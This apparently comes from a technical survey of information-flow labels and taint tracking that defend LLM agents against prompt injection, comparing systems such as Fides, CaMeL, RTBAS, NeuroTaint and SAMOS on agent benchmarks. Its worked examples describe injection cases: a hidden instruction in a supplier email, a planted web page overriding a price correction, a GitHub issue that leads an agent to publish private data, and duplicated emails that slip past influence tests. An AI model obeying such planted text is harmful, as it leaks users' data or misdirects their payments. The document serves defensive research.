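Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o and o1, so the absolute scores are out of date. The most comparable rerun comes from Kolluri and colleagues, who used the same benchmark and policies. With o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, the basic planner with checks completed 35.5% of tasks without human approval, and Fides completed 50.1%. The advantage of Fides was thus 8 points with GPT-4o, 16 with o1 and about 15 with o3-mini. (Their own planner, Prudentia, scored higher still.)

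They also object to how earlier papers, including the one on Fides, present the drop in task completion. Those papers compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unrestricted one. Many real products instead ask the user to approve each consequential action. An agent that did this, running on o3-mini, completed only 24.3% of tasks without an approval. Compared with that agent, one with label checks can do more on its own, even with the basic planner. Which comparison is fair depends on whether anyone would let the agent run unprotected, and probably few people would if it could send money.

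*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) independently tested the Fides label policy on AgentDojo's built-in GPT-4o agent, which does not hide data in variables. It measured 33.2% utility without attacks and 34.4% with them. The closest figure in the Fides paper is 41.9%, for the basic planner. The gap suggests that details of the setup matter, but both studies put a plain agent's utility under these rules well below half. An alternative policy in the 2026 study, based on where data came from, reached 62.5%. A policy can also gain utility by allowing more, so a fair comparison must include what each policy guarantees.

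Very small reported losses call for similar caution. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of at most three points on eight benchmarks for a system that tracks provenance and checks each call against the user's request. The paper distinguishes this tested version from a certified one. The tested version may restore a call that the provenance check had blocked, which can undo the separation that the certified version guarantees. The reported loss therefore does not measure how much that guarantee reduces performance.

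Published figures for CaMeL disagree widely. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran the released code on AgentDojo through an adapter. CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks without attacks (29.9%) and 195 of 629 attacked runs (31.0%), and no attack succeeded. SecureClaw's own system, which lets the model choose its next call after each result, completed 59 of the 97 tasks, but some attacks succeeded against it. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in task completion in the original CaMeL and Fides papers at up to 30%, which would leave CaMeL's completion rate far above 30% on any model that does well unprotected.

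Part of the disagreement may come from documentation. CaMeL's planner writes its program in advance, so it needs to know the format of each tool's output, while an ordinary agent can look at the output itself. AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't include these formats. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* found that CaMeL needed them to reach reasonable utility, and notes that the original evaluation also added them. Writing the extra documentation is a modest, one-time job for a developer, but a test without it would greatly understate CaMeL's utility.

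*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* reports utility for TACIT in a range comparable to CaMeL's on the same models. A difference between two planners in the same paper is usually meaningful, but a ranking assembled from several papers isn't, because papers use different models, tool descriptions, policies and versions of the benchmark. The number of attacked runs also varies, from 629 in SecureClaw to 949 in SPA.

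### Tasks that change as they run

AgentDojo's tasks are also short and mostly predictable. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AgentDyn* that the tasks take 3.5 steps and involve 1.4 applications on average, and that only 6 of the 97 require the agent to replan along the way. That is well below the 20 or so that Costa and colleagues call data-dependent, probably because a plan with an "if" can cover some of those without replanning.

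The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life, and 560 combinations of a task and an attack. The tasks average 7.1 steps and 3.2 applications. Every task requires the agent to handle something the user didn't mention. A shop may refuse to complete an order until the agent enters a one-time code it has just emailed, or GitHub may report a conflict and tell the agent to fetch the latest version first. These instructions come from outside sources, as an attacker's would, but the agent has to follow them to finish the task.

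Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of these tasks, GPT-5.1 61.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 71.7%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed none of the tasks with any of the 12 models tested. Li and colleagues attribute the failed tasks to its fixed plan, which can't respond to an unforeseen request for a code. DRIFT, a defence that also starts from a plan but can revise it, completed 30.0% with GPT-4o and 28.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

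The zeros support the point that a plan written in advance can't handle surprises, but they probably overstate it. *AutoDojo* (2026), another study of prompt-injection defences, left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL would need extensive policies written for each setting. A missing policy or output format could produce a zero as easily as a fixed plan could. *AutoDojo* also sorts the 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. The request leaves open which action to take in 12 tasks, leaves open only the details in 30, and is fully specified in 18. CaMeL failed the fully specified tasks as well. Some of those will involve a surprise like the emailed code, but an experienced developer might have written a branch for such a common obstacle.

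Li and colleagues did not test Fides, which could in principle do better because it queries its planner after every result. If the shop's request for a code comes from a trusted part of the site, the planner can fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract the code, and pass it on in a variable without reading it. But if the request is in untrusted text, the planner has to read that text first, and the policy then blocks the purchase. The result would therefore depend heavily on the labels. AgentDyn gives developers some basis for choosing them, since it uses real sender addresses such as GitHub's and puts attacks where outsiders could plausibly write, such as in advertisements. AgentDojo, by contrast, places an attack in the main text of a person's own website.

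Utility also falls as tasks get longer, with or without labels. Under attack, GPT-4o with no defence completed all of AgentDyn's two-step tasks but only 23.6% of those with more than ten steps. A study of label checks on long tasks would need an unprotected agent for comparison, to separate the effect of the checks from errors that the model makes anyway.

The results above include no such study, and AgentDojo's tasks are too short to substitute for one. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo average 4.9 tool calls, and data from one step feeds another 1.2 times. The plans that Foerster and colleagues generated for agents operating a computer average 41.1 tool calls and 21.4 such transfers. Label creep has little room to develop in five calls, but in a plan of forty, a single untrusted result that reaches the planner early could restrict most of the work.

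The Fides experiments also provide little evidence about secrecy labels, because the planner did not hide confidential data. AgentDojo's tasks are too short to show how quickly reader sets would shrink in a company where every document has its own list of permitted readers.

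## Estimating which inputs influenced an output

On AgentDojo, the basic planner lost much of its utility on calls that did not depend on the untrusted text in its history. Variables prevent this only while the model doesn't need to read the text. Another remedy lets the model read everything, estimates which messages affected each output, and gives the output only those messages' labels. The ledger total would then keep the label (T, {user, accountant}) even if the agent had already read the supplier's email.

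The estimate can be wrong, and an attacker may have written part of the text it is based on. A system that overlooks the attacker's influence would label the attacker's tool call as trusted. Some methods avoid this by using the estimate only to choose a smaller input. They run the model again on that input and discard the first output, so the excluded text can't influence the new output even if the estimate is wrong. Methods that label or audit the original output lack this protection.

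### Searching for a smaller input

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed a procedure that can wrap around an existing model. Let C be the set of documents in the model's context, where a document is any piece of text, including an earlier model output. The procedure works like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt and all of C to get an output y.
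2. Join the labels of everything in C to get the conservative label L.
3. Take a less restrictive label L′ and keep only the documents it permits, C′ = {c ∈ C : ℓ(c) ⊑ L′}. Test whether y is still about as likely when the model has only C′. If so, continue the search with labels below L′.
4. Choose one of the least restrictive labels that passed, and run the model again on the documents it permits to get a new output y′.
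5. Return y′ with that label and throw y away.

The test in step 3 uses perplexity, which is low when the model gives each token of a text a high probability. If pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of n tokens, given the documents and the tokens before it, then

PP(y | C) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

The smaller set passes if

PP(y | C′) − PP(y | C) ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets.

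Suppose y has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.8 given all the documents, so its perplexity is 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the probabilities fall to 0.75 without the untrusted documents, the perplexity rises to 1.33. The difference of 0.08 is within the tolerance of 0.2 used in the paper's agent experiment. If instead three tokens stay at 0.8 and the fourth falls to 0.01, the perplexity rises to about 3.74 and the set fails.

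In the ledger example, y is the call that sends the total to the accountant, and the conservative label is (U, {user}). The label (T, {user, accountant}) permits the request and the ledger but not the email. Since the call hardly depends on the email, the model should be about as likely to generate the call without it. The model then generates the call again without the email, and the new call passes both policies.

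Now suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to report a lower total. The first output contains the lower figure. That figure is unlikely given only the request and the ledger, so the search should keep the label (U, {user}) and the policy should block the call. If the search wrongly accepted the smaller set, the second run would still omit the hidden instruction, and the model would most likely send the correct total.

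This second run matters because perplexity is an average. In a message of 100 tokens, 99 might keep a probability of 0.8 while one, perhaps a digit in an account number, falls from 0.8 to 0.01. The message's perplexity rises only from 1.25 to about 1.31, so the smaller set passes. If the system kept the original message and gave it the new label, it would mark the attacker's account number as trusted. Regenerating the message means the model has to produce the number from the permitted documents.

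The procedure can also fail in an agent loop. If a tool result is missing from the history, the model may call the tool again as if for the first time. In the ledger example, it might fetch the email a second time instead of sending the total.

### How often the search lowers a label

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the search on three datasets of their own, using the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 (2023). As a baseline, they asked the same models which documents had influenced the output.

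| Test and measure | Search, 7B | Search, 70B | Asking, 7B | Asking, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal records: finds exactly the right labels | 85.9% | 85.9% | 1.6% | 12.7% |
| News articles: lowers the label where possible | 56.7% | 39.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Agent conversations: lowers the label where possible | 85% | 95% | 45% | 80% |

The first test used made-up social security numbers and dates of birth scattered over many documents, with some facts repeated. Each question came with 14 documents that all had different labels, so there were 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations of labels. The search found the right labels in most cases when an extra step removed irrelevant labels first, and about 81% of the time without that step.

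The news test paired reliable articles with unreliable ones on the same subject. Of the 3,465 questions, only 647 had an answer that didn't need the unreliable article. A rule that marked every answer as unreliable would therefore have been right in 81% of cases, whereas the search assigned exactly the right label in about 74%. The search correctly lowered many labels, but it also lowered some that it shouldn't have. According to the paper's introduction, the method improves the label in at least half of the cases on all datasets, but that isn't true of the larger model on this test.

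The agent test is the most relevant one, but it has only 40 short conversations, and the label could be lowered in 20 of them. The search lowered it in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. Asking the larger model directly worked in 16, three fewer than the search with the same model.

When Siddiqui and colleagues gave the search the correct answer instead of the model's first output, the search made no errors on this dataset. Its errors had come from cases where the model answered badly even though it had all the documents. The search measures what supports the first output, so a poor first output gives it little useful information.

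They also compared the regenerated answers with reference answers, using a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. Regeneration changed the average score by no more than 0.025 when the untrusted document was unnecessary, but lowered it by more than 0.3 when a necessary document was left out. A wrong estimate can make the answer much worse, but it doesn't put untrusted text into a trusted answer.

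The results depended heavily on the tolerance, λ. If λ is too low, the search keeps restrictive labels for trivial reasons, and if it is too high, the search drops documents that the answer needs. The best value was much higher for the news articles than for the personal records, so a developer can't expect one setting to suit every application.

The amount of computation depends on the labels. With only T and U, the procedure needs one extra test and one extra generation. A test takes less work than a generation, since the model only has to score a text that already exists. If the labels form a single ranking, the search stops at the first one that fails, so six levels require at most five tests. But if every document has its own label, as when an agent works in a company where each document has its own list of readers, the number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of documents.

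Costa and colleagues write that Fides could use this method but left it out for simplicity.

### Selecting relevant history in RTBAS

A search is slow for an agent that makes many calls. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, replace it with a "dependency screener" that selects the relevant parts of the history in one pass. The program divides the history into labelled regions, such as the subject and body of an email. For each model output, it then

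1. has the screener mark the regions that the next output needs,
2. joins the labels of those regions,
3. blanks out every region whose label is not at or below that join,
4. queries the model with what remains, and
5. checks any tool call against the policy, asking the user for approval if it fails.

The program removes text by label, not by relevance. With only the labels T and U, the screener can remove either all the untrusted text or none of it. If the next call needs one outside email, every other outside email stays in the input, including any that contains an attack. The call is labeled U, so the policy still works, but a user who has to approve it may be looking at a call that an irrelevant email has altered. The method helps most when a call needs no untrusted text.

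Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first uses a separate model call as a judge. The program puts numbered markers around the regions, and the judge lists the regions that matter for the next step. An attack in the history could mislead the judge, but the judge's answer only determines what the next call may read.

The second screener uses attention scores, which measure how heavily a transformer weights each earlier token when it computes the next one. The agent's model writes a preliminary output from the full history. A small open model then processes the same text, and the program estimates how much harder each output token would have been to predict without each input token. The program summarises these scores for each region and passes them to a small neural network, which classifies the region as relevant or not. The agent's model then writes its real output from the reduced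 history.

This screener uses one model's attention to explain another model's behaviour. In a preliminary study with OPT-125m, a very small model, 74% to 86% of the scores for irrelevant data fell below 0.2 on a scale up to 1. A simple cutoff at 0.2 would have missed 14% of the relevant data when GPT-4o had produced the output, and 44% when Claude had. The trained network was right on 81% of its test data.

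Siddiqui and colleagues are sceptical of simple attention scores because transformers often give some tokens high attention regardless of their content and tend to neglect material in the middle of a long input. The trained network may correct for some of this, but its training data came from 40 AgentDojo cases, and the main evaluation also used AgentDojo.

In that evaluation, GPT-4o ran the agent, and the program skipped forbidden calls instead of asking a user. Without attacks, utility was 10% lower with the judge and 7.4% lower with attention than with no defence. Under attack, the loss was less than 1% with the judge and 3% with attention, because the undefended agent also did worse. No attack that violated the policy succeeded. One attack was in text labelled as coming from the user, so the system didn't track it.

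The averages combine very different results across settings. In travel and the office workspace, the protected agents did slightly better than the undefended one. They completed only 33% of Slack tasks with attention and 22% with the judge. Many of these tasks require the agent to read an outside website and act on it, so the agent needs the untrusted text and a perfect screener would have kept it.

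Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks about private data in shopping, flight booking and payments. An agent that asked for approval before every call did so unnecessarily in 11 of them. This fell to 3 with the judge screener and 6 with the attention screener. Each screener missed 4 cases in which a call needed private data, compared with 19 for a system that always hid such data. The paper swaps its written definitions of these two error rates, but its results make clear which is which. A miss makes the task fail but doesn't leak data, because the model never receives the data it needed.

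Attention looks worse on a stricter measure, for which the researchers recorded the categories of private data each call used and compared them with the labels. The judge labeled 70% of calls exactly right, and attention 57.3%. Assuming that every call uses all the private data in the history was right for 56.7% of calls, so attention hardly improved on this conservative rule.

Both screeners roughly doubled the cost and duration of a run. On banking tasks, the average cost rose from 1.5 cents to 2.8 cents with the attention screener and 3.2 cents with the judge. The average time rose from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 seconds with the attention screener and 9.7 seconds with the judge.

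### What regeneration guarantees

The safety argument for both methods is that an attacker can't influence the text of an output through a document the model didn't receive. This holds even if the attacker completely fools the search or the screener.

An attacker can still make the agent less useful. Siddiqui and colleagues note that distracting text in an untrusted document can prevent the search from finding a better label. The policy then blocks a legitimate call, as it would have under the conservative rule.

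Neither paper discusses a subtler weakness. The label covers the documents that the second run read, but untrusted text may have helped choose them. Suppose Ana's price list gives €40, Ben's later correction raises it to €45, and a planted web page tells the model to ignore the correction. The labels are sets of possible authors, and the policy trusts Ana and Ben.

The first output gives a price of €40. With only Ana's and Ben's documents, the model would give €45, so this pair fails the test. Ana's list with the web page passes, and so does Ana's list alone. The second run therefore receives only Ana's list and gives €40 with the label {Ana}, which omits the attacker even though the attacker changed the price.

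This can't happen with only T and U, because a trusted run always includes both Ana's and Ben's documents. The attacker can affect whether the trusted output appears, but not what it contains. The danger comes from letting the search choose among several acceptable sets. A developer can avoid it by fixing the required label before the call and including everything at or below that label. Siddiqui and colleagues mention this option as a way to save work when the required label is known in advance. It is a limited form of secure multi-execution, a classical security method that runs a program once for each label.

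Fixing the label in advance doesn't prevent every leak of confidential data. If an agent sends a public message only when a private diary is irrelevant, anyone who receives the message learns something about the diary. Fides permits a similar leak through the agent's choice of actions.

### Auditing the original output

Regeneration isn't possible once an agent has acted. An investigator who wants to know whether a web page caused yesterday's email has only the log to work from. *Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, a tool that examines completed runs and reports flows from untrusted sources to sensitive tool calls, including flows that pass through stored memory and reappear days later.

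NeuroTaint first adds a unique code to each source's output and checks whether the code appears in a tool call's arguments. It then checks whether the output and the arguments share sequences of text or have similar meanings, measuring similarity in meaning by converting both to vectors and comparing their directions. For long sources, it repeats the comparison on smaller chunks so that the harmless text on a page doesn't mask one planted paragraph.

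If none of these comparisons finds a match, NeuroTaint tests for implicit flows. It replaces the source's output in the log with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and has a model predict whether the agent would still have made the call. According to the prompt in the paper, the agent is not run again, so the evidence is weaker than a rerun would give. The model also generates the confidence score, which is not a measured probability.

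The paper tests NeuroTaint on its own benchmark, TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted data is supposed to reach or influence a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real flows found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.928. A baseline that the paper calls FIDES scored 0.522.

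This comparison is weak evidence about the real Fides. The baseline looks for known paths from source tools to sink tools. It raised no alarms on four of the frameworks and missed 23 of the 40 implicit flows. The basic planner in Fides would mark every call after an untrusted read, so it would catch those implicit flows if the source were labeled correctly. Flagging all 400 scenarios would find every flow, with half the alarms correct, for an F1 score of 0.667, which is higher than the baseline's.

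The breakdown by type of scenario is more informative for over-tainting:

| Scenarios without a flow | Number | NeuroTaint's false alarms | Baseline's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and sink both occur, unconnected | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Several sources or overlapping topics | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Model could know the content already | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Clean runs | 40 | 0 | 0 |

NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 cases where the call concerned the same topic as an untrusted source that hadn't contributed to it. Its low overall rate of false alarms depends on the benchmark having ten times as many cases without this overlap. In real work, an agent's sources are often about the same topic, because the agent searched for it.

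The result for the 140 easier cases may also be inflated. The paper gives 0.60 as the ordinary threshold for similar meaning, but 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If those policies cover the scenarios without a flow, the tool was less sensitive in the cases where it was supposed to flag nothing.

The correct answers in TaintBench come from the design of each scenario, not from what happened in each run. The main results used GPT-4.1 mini. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. The paper explains that stronger models may resist an attack before it reaches a sensitive call, so many of these apparent misses could be runs in which no flow occurred.

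NeuroTaint is fast enough for routine use, adding an average of 0.25 seconds per run after the agent has finished. It could help a developer find suspicious runs in a large log. If it were used to block tool calls, it would let through any attack it failed to detect, and an attacker could keep rewording an attack until it went undetected.

### Two sources that state the same fact

A method that removes one input at a time and reruns the agent can miss influence when two inputs have the same effect. Suppose an agent deletes Friday's meeting from a calendar after two outside emails say it is off. If either email is removed, the other still leads the agent to delete the meeting, so the method finds no influence from either, even though the agent would have kept the meeting if it had seen neither.

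NeuroTaint tests sources in this way. The paper covers the case where a decision needs two sources together. Removing either one then changes the result, so the tool reports both. When two sources are redundant, removing just one doesn't change the result, so the individual tests miss both. An attacker who can send two emails could exploit this by putting the same instruction in each. Only the text comparison might still catch the emails, but it may have little to match, because the call to delete the meeting may contain only an event number.

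The search by Siddiqui and colleagues handles this case correctly because it removes all documents above a given label at once. With both emails gone, the model is unlikely to delete the meeting, so the call remains untrusted. If one of the emails came from a verified organiser, the trusted documents would be enough to justify the call, and it could get the label T. Siddiqui and colleagues describe this as a form of endorsement, in which a trusted source makes an untrusted claim usable by repeating it.

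A fairer way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, from game theory. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result when it is added. With two identical emails, whichever comes first gets all the credit, so each receives a value of ½. With ten copies, each receives ¹⁄₁₀. A system that ignored any source below 0.2 would ignore all ten, even though together they fully determined the decision. To avoid this, the system would have to add up the values of all sources with the same label before applying the threshold. Computing exact values also requires testing every subset of the inputs, which is 2¹⁴ = 16,384 tests for 14 documents.

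These cases complicate the definition of over-tainting as labelling an output with a source that did not influence it. When the test removes one email at a time, neither seems to have influenced the output, but leaving both out of the label would be under-tainting. The test must therefore remove groups of sources, and for security the natural group is every source the policy doesn't trust.

### Matching values instead of estimating influence

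Before a tool call, PACE, the system by Li and colleagues, compares each argument with the values that have appeared in the run so far and links any matching argument to the earlier value and its origin. It does not try to determine what happened inside the model. It also looks for protected data in a fixed set of encodings, such as base64, a common way to write binary data as text. This check can miss a paraphrase, a translation or a value split into pieces.

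Such matching follows explicit flows, and PACE leaves control influence out of the graph it uses to decide what to block. It relies on a separate check of whether the user's request authorises the call's effects, and that check produced most of the security gain in a comparison of 1,167 paired cases. PACE is therefore more an authorisation system with some provenance tracking than a solution to over-tainting. If a user has authorised payments to a supplier, for example, the request alone can't show whether an untrusted email caused the agent to make a particular payment.

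### Labels that measure the amount of influence

A label usually records only whether a source may have influenced an output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes "soft" labels that record how much information the output carries about each source. An email that contributed a whole paragraph to the output would count for more than one that was only in the history.

The idea comes from quantitative information flow, which measures a leak by how much an output reduces uncertainty about a secret. If S is the secret and Y the output, a standard measure is

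I(S; Y) = H(S) − H(S | Y)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about S in bits, and H(S | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once someone has seen Y. A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits of uncertainty. An output that always shows the last digit leaks log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

*GIF* (2026) applies this approach to model calls. A model first converts each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF slightly changes the embeddings of one part of the input and measures how much the probabilities of the possible outputs change. If they hardly change, little information flows from that part. A policy could then intervene only when the information flow exceeds a certain amount. The method requires access to the embeddings, which companies that offer models over the internet generally don't provide.

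*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) uses a coarser scale for ordinary programs that call a language model. It treats each call as a channel and sorts what happens to an input into five levels, from surviving word for word to being blocked completely. Five levels are easier to write into a policy than a number of bits, but someone still has to decide which levels are safe.

An output can leak little information on average but still sometimes cause a serious leak. Suppose an agent's reply reveals only whether a random four-digit PIN is 1234. This leaks about 0.0015 bits on average, because the answer is almost always no. But when the answer is yes, the reader learns the entire PIN. A threshold on average leakage would allow this reply.

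The equivalent for integrity is an email that has no effect unless it contains a particular instruction. GIF measures the effect of small changes around the actual text, so it may find almost no flow from a harmless delivery notice. The supplier's next email would have to be measured separately, and an attacker could try to write one that changes a payment while keeping the measured flow low.

The typed answers in Fides also limit how much an input can influence the output, but the limit comes from the allowed format. A Boolean carries at most one bit whatever the attacker writes, so a policy can rely on that limit before anyone reads the email. A measured flow describes the particular email that arrived, and is more useful for deciding which sources a person should examine first.

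## Keeping taint in separate contexts

An agent can also read the supplier's email in one context and send the ledger total from another. The label U then stays with the first context, and nobody has to estimate which inputs influenced which outputs.

### The unit of labelling

A tracker can attach one label to a whole session or to something as small as one field of a tool result. If any of the data under a label is untrusted, the tracker treats all of it as untrusted, so labeling larger units causes more over-tainting. With smaller units, the tracker must trace more precisely where each piece of data came from, and a mistake can cause under-tainting.

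| Unit | What shares one label | What the system has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Everything since the agent connected to its tools | Which tools handle confidential data |
| Agent | Everything one agent has seen | What agents send each other |
| Message | One tool result or model output | Which messages the model received |
| Memory item | One stored fact | Which parts of a conversation the fact came from |
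| Field | One value in a tool result | Who can write to that field |

*Ghost in the Agent* labels even smaller units, fragments of data, and gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1.

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, presents SAMOS, a coarse-grained design for agents that connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. All tool calls pass through a gateway, which keeps one confidentiality level for the whole session. A developer or administrator marks each tool as high or low for the data it reads, and again for the places it writes to. SAMOS doesn't change the planner or hide anything from the model.

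The thesis applies this to a known attack on GitHub's tool server. A user asks the agent to deal with the open issues in a public repository. One issue contains a planted request to read all the author's repositories and add personal information about the author to the public repository's README. Without protection, the agent reads a private repository and publishes what it finds. With SAMOS, reading the public issue marks the session as low, and the gateway blocks the agent from opening the private repository.

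The confidentiality rule in Fides would have allowed the agent to read the private repository and blocked only the public commit. SAMOS stops the attack earlier, but it would also stop a developer from having the agent compare a public bug report with private code. Ntousakis demonstrates SAMOS on this one case, so it's unclear how many legitimate tasks it would block. When a confidential session needs public information, he suggests opening a separate session with a different agent, but leaves this to future work.

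Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose labelling individual memory items, for agents that remember things from one session to the next. In their example, a session contains a user preference, a private email and an excerpt from a web page. A single label for the session would be

(T, public) ⊔ (T, secret) ⊔ (U, public) = (U, secret)

so even the user's own preference would go into memory as untrusted and secret. AgentKernel instead labels each item in five steps:

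1. Divide the conversation into segments with known origins.
2. Pick out facts that may be worth storing.
3. For each fact, find the segments that support it.
4. Search for the least restrictive labels that still support the fact, within a set tolerance.
5. Keep every such label, if none of them is less restrictive than another.

The last step matters when a fact has more than one source. Suppose the private email and the web page both give the date of a conference. The date can then take the label (T, secret) from the email or (U, public) from the page. Joining the two labels would give (U, secret), which is worse than either.

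The search resembles the one by Siddiqui and colleagues, but none of the five steps rewrites the fact using only its supporting segments. A web page could therefore affect a stored fact's wording without affecting its label.

This approach also depends on separating trusted from untrusted segments correctly. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can write text that blurs the boundary between them, which can make a label too permissive. Session labels avoid this risk, but Zou and colleagues consider them unusable because a single web excerpt taints the whole session. As a backstop, AgentKernel limits which files and network addresses each tool can reach. That would stop a tool from contacting an attacker's server, but not from paying the wrong account through the user's usual bank.

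Finer-grained labels in storage also stop helping once a single model call reads the items together, because this joins their labels again. To keep the labels separate, the agent has to process the items in separate contexts.

### Dividing a task among several agents

One way to keep taint in separate contexts is to split a task among several agents, each with its own history. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studies how much this helps, using a simulation without a language model. It represents a task as a random network of up to 20 tool calls, some of which need the output of others, and assigns the calls at random to between 5 and 20 agents.

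An agent that receives high-label data from a call keeps that label until the task ends. When an agent needs output from another agent but has no direct link to it, the data travels by the shortest route, and every agent on the way also picks up the label.

Suppose one agent reads the supplier's email, another reads the ledger, a third sends messages, and all of them communicate through a coordinator. When the email agent reports what it read, the coordinator becomes tainted. If the ledger agent then sends the total through the coordinator, the messaging agent becomes tainted too. If the ledger agent had sent the total directly to the messaging agent, it would have arrived untainted.

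The study measures utility loss as

loss = calls that introduce or run with a high label ÷ all calls

and excess loss as the difference from an ideal network, in which every pair of agents that needs to communicate has a direct link and there are no other links.

With five agents and one sensitive call, excess loss grew as tasks got longer. The main experiment used 1,000 task networks of 20 calls and 10 million simulated runs for each arrangement of agents. With four sensitive calls, excess loss was about 5 percentage points for a star, where everything goes through a central agent, 4 for a hierarchy and 3 for a ring. A mesh, which links every agent to every other, matched the ideal network.

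Gregory and colleagues then compared the structure of nine five-agent networks with their average loss. Density, the share of all possible links that exist, had a rank correlation of −0.96 with loss, so denser networks nearly always lost less. But nine networks is a small sample, and five of them were single random draws.

Adding agents also reduced loss, because each agent then handled fewer calls and had less chance to mix unrelated data. However, the number of links to monitor can grow quadratically. A mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, or 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20. A random network of 20 agents in which each possible link exists with probability 0.3 would have about 57 links. Gregory and colleagues found that such networks can come close to the mesh's results.

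Grouping the sensitive tools in a few agents lowered the loss in every arrangement. In the less connected arrangements, grouping helped the ideal network even more, so the excess loss over that ideal rose. The lower total loss matters more to a developer than the larger gap.

The loss figures measure the share of calls with a high label, not the rate of task failure. An excess of 5 points means that one more call in 20 had a high label. Such a call may still be allowed, as when an agent replies to its user, while a single blocked call can ruin a whole task. The figures also include the sensitive calls themselves. If a task of 20 calls has ten of them, the loss is at least 50% in any arrangement, and over-tainting causes none of that 50%.

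Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone can't prevent this loss, and that developers also need ways to lower labels. Part of that conclusion depends on their assumption that an agent remembers everything it has seen until the task ends. If a system discarded an agent's history after each job, taint would not pass from that job to the next.

### Isolated subcomputations

Programming-language researchers had a mechanism for this before anyone applied labels to language models. Stefan, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*, describe LIO, a library for the language Haskell. LIO keeps one "current label" for a running computation. Reading data with the label ℓ_d changes the current label from ℓ_cur to

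ℓ_cur ⊔ ℓ_d

and the computation may write to a place with the label ℓ_e only if ℓ_cur ⊑ ℓ_e. The context label in the basic planner behaves in the same way and causes the same problem, which Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2015), in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, call "over tainting".

LIO's remedy is an operation called `toLabeled`, which runs part of a program in a separate context:

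1. The programmer chooses a label ℓ for the result before the subcomputation starts.
2. The subcomputation runs, and its own current label rises as it reads data.
3. When it finishes, LIO checks that its final label is at or below ℓ, attaches ℓ to the result, and restores the parent's earlier label.

The parent can store the labelled result or pass it on without changing its own current label. If it opens the result, the parent's current label rises to include the result's label, ℓ.

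The programmer has to choose ℓ in advance because programs can inspect labels. If the result's label depended on whether the subcomputation had opened a secret file, the label alone could leak information about the secret to the parent.

LIO also has a "clearance", an upper limit on the current label, and a computation can't read anything that would raise its label above it. For an agent, a clearance would prevent the planner from accidentally opening an outside email and losing the ability to send messages. The refusal in SAMOS works much like a clearance that takes effect after the first public read.

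Isolation doesn't hide whether the subcomputation finishes. *Cryptographically Secure Information Flow Control on Key-Value Stores* (2017), which builds on LIO, describes LIO's guarantee as "termination-insensitive", meaning that it doesn't cover what an observer can learn from a program that never ends. Buiras and colleagues note that concurrent programs aren't allowed to use `toLabeled`. In such programs, other threads could observe when the subcomputation finishes. An agent that waits for a helper has a similar weakness, since a hostile page could keep the helper busy or make it fail.

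*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies LIO to agents directly. The agent acts by writing Haskell programs, and before each program runs, a type checker rejects it if it doesn't fit the policy. A subagent can read untrusted data inside an isolated subcomputation and return a labelled value, which the outer agent can't read without raising its own label. Unlike a quarantined model, the subagent may call tools, under a policy at least as strict as the outer agent's.

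*L3M* (2026) restricts what a subagent reading untrusted text can return. When an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write, a fresh subagent with no project files or network access reads each page and answers whether it reports a fault in a particular component. A program accepts only one of three fixed words as the answer. According to the paper, this helps only if the sorting agent doesn't also fetch the page itself.

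### Recovering from a blocked call

*APPA* adds isolated subcomputations to an ordinary agent loop, along with other ways to continue after a failed check. Its labels consist of a reader set and a trust level, much as in Fides, but it applies them at two points.

The first check runs before a tool call and uses the label the context would have afterwards, L ⊔ d, where L is the current context label and d is the label the developer declared for the tool's result. This matters for tools that read and send data in one step. One tool in the paper reads a confidential finance document and emails it to an outside address. The context contains nothing confidential before the call, so a check on L alone would allow the call. The join with d includes the document's reader set, so the check blocks the call before the tool reads or sends anything.

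The second check examines the actual result before it enters the history, because a tool may return data that is more restricted than its developer declared. If a tool has no declared label, APPA treats the result's label as unknown and tries to determine it only when a guarded action depends on it. If APPA can't determine the label, it blocks the action.

When a call fails because the context is untrusted or the recipient is not a permitted reader, reading more data can't help, as joins only make labels more restrictive. APPA therefore searches the options that the developer has registered and offers the agent those that would work:

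- An authority can approve the call. This may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and each has a stated limit on what it may approve.
- A trusted program can transform the data, for example by removing personal details.
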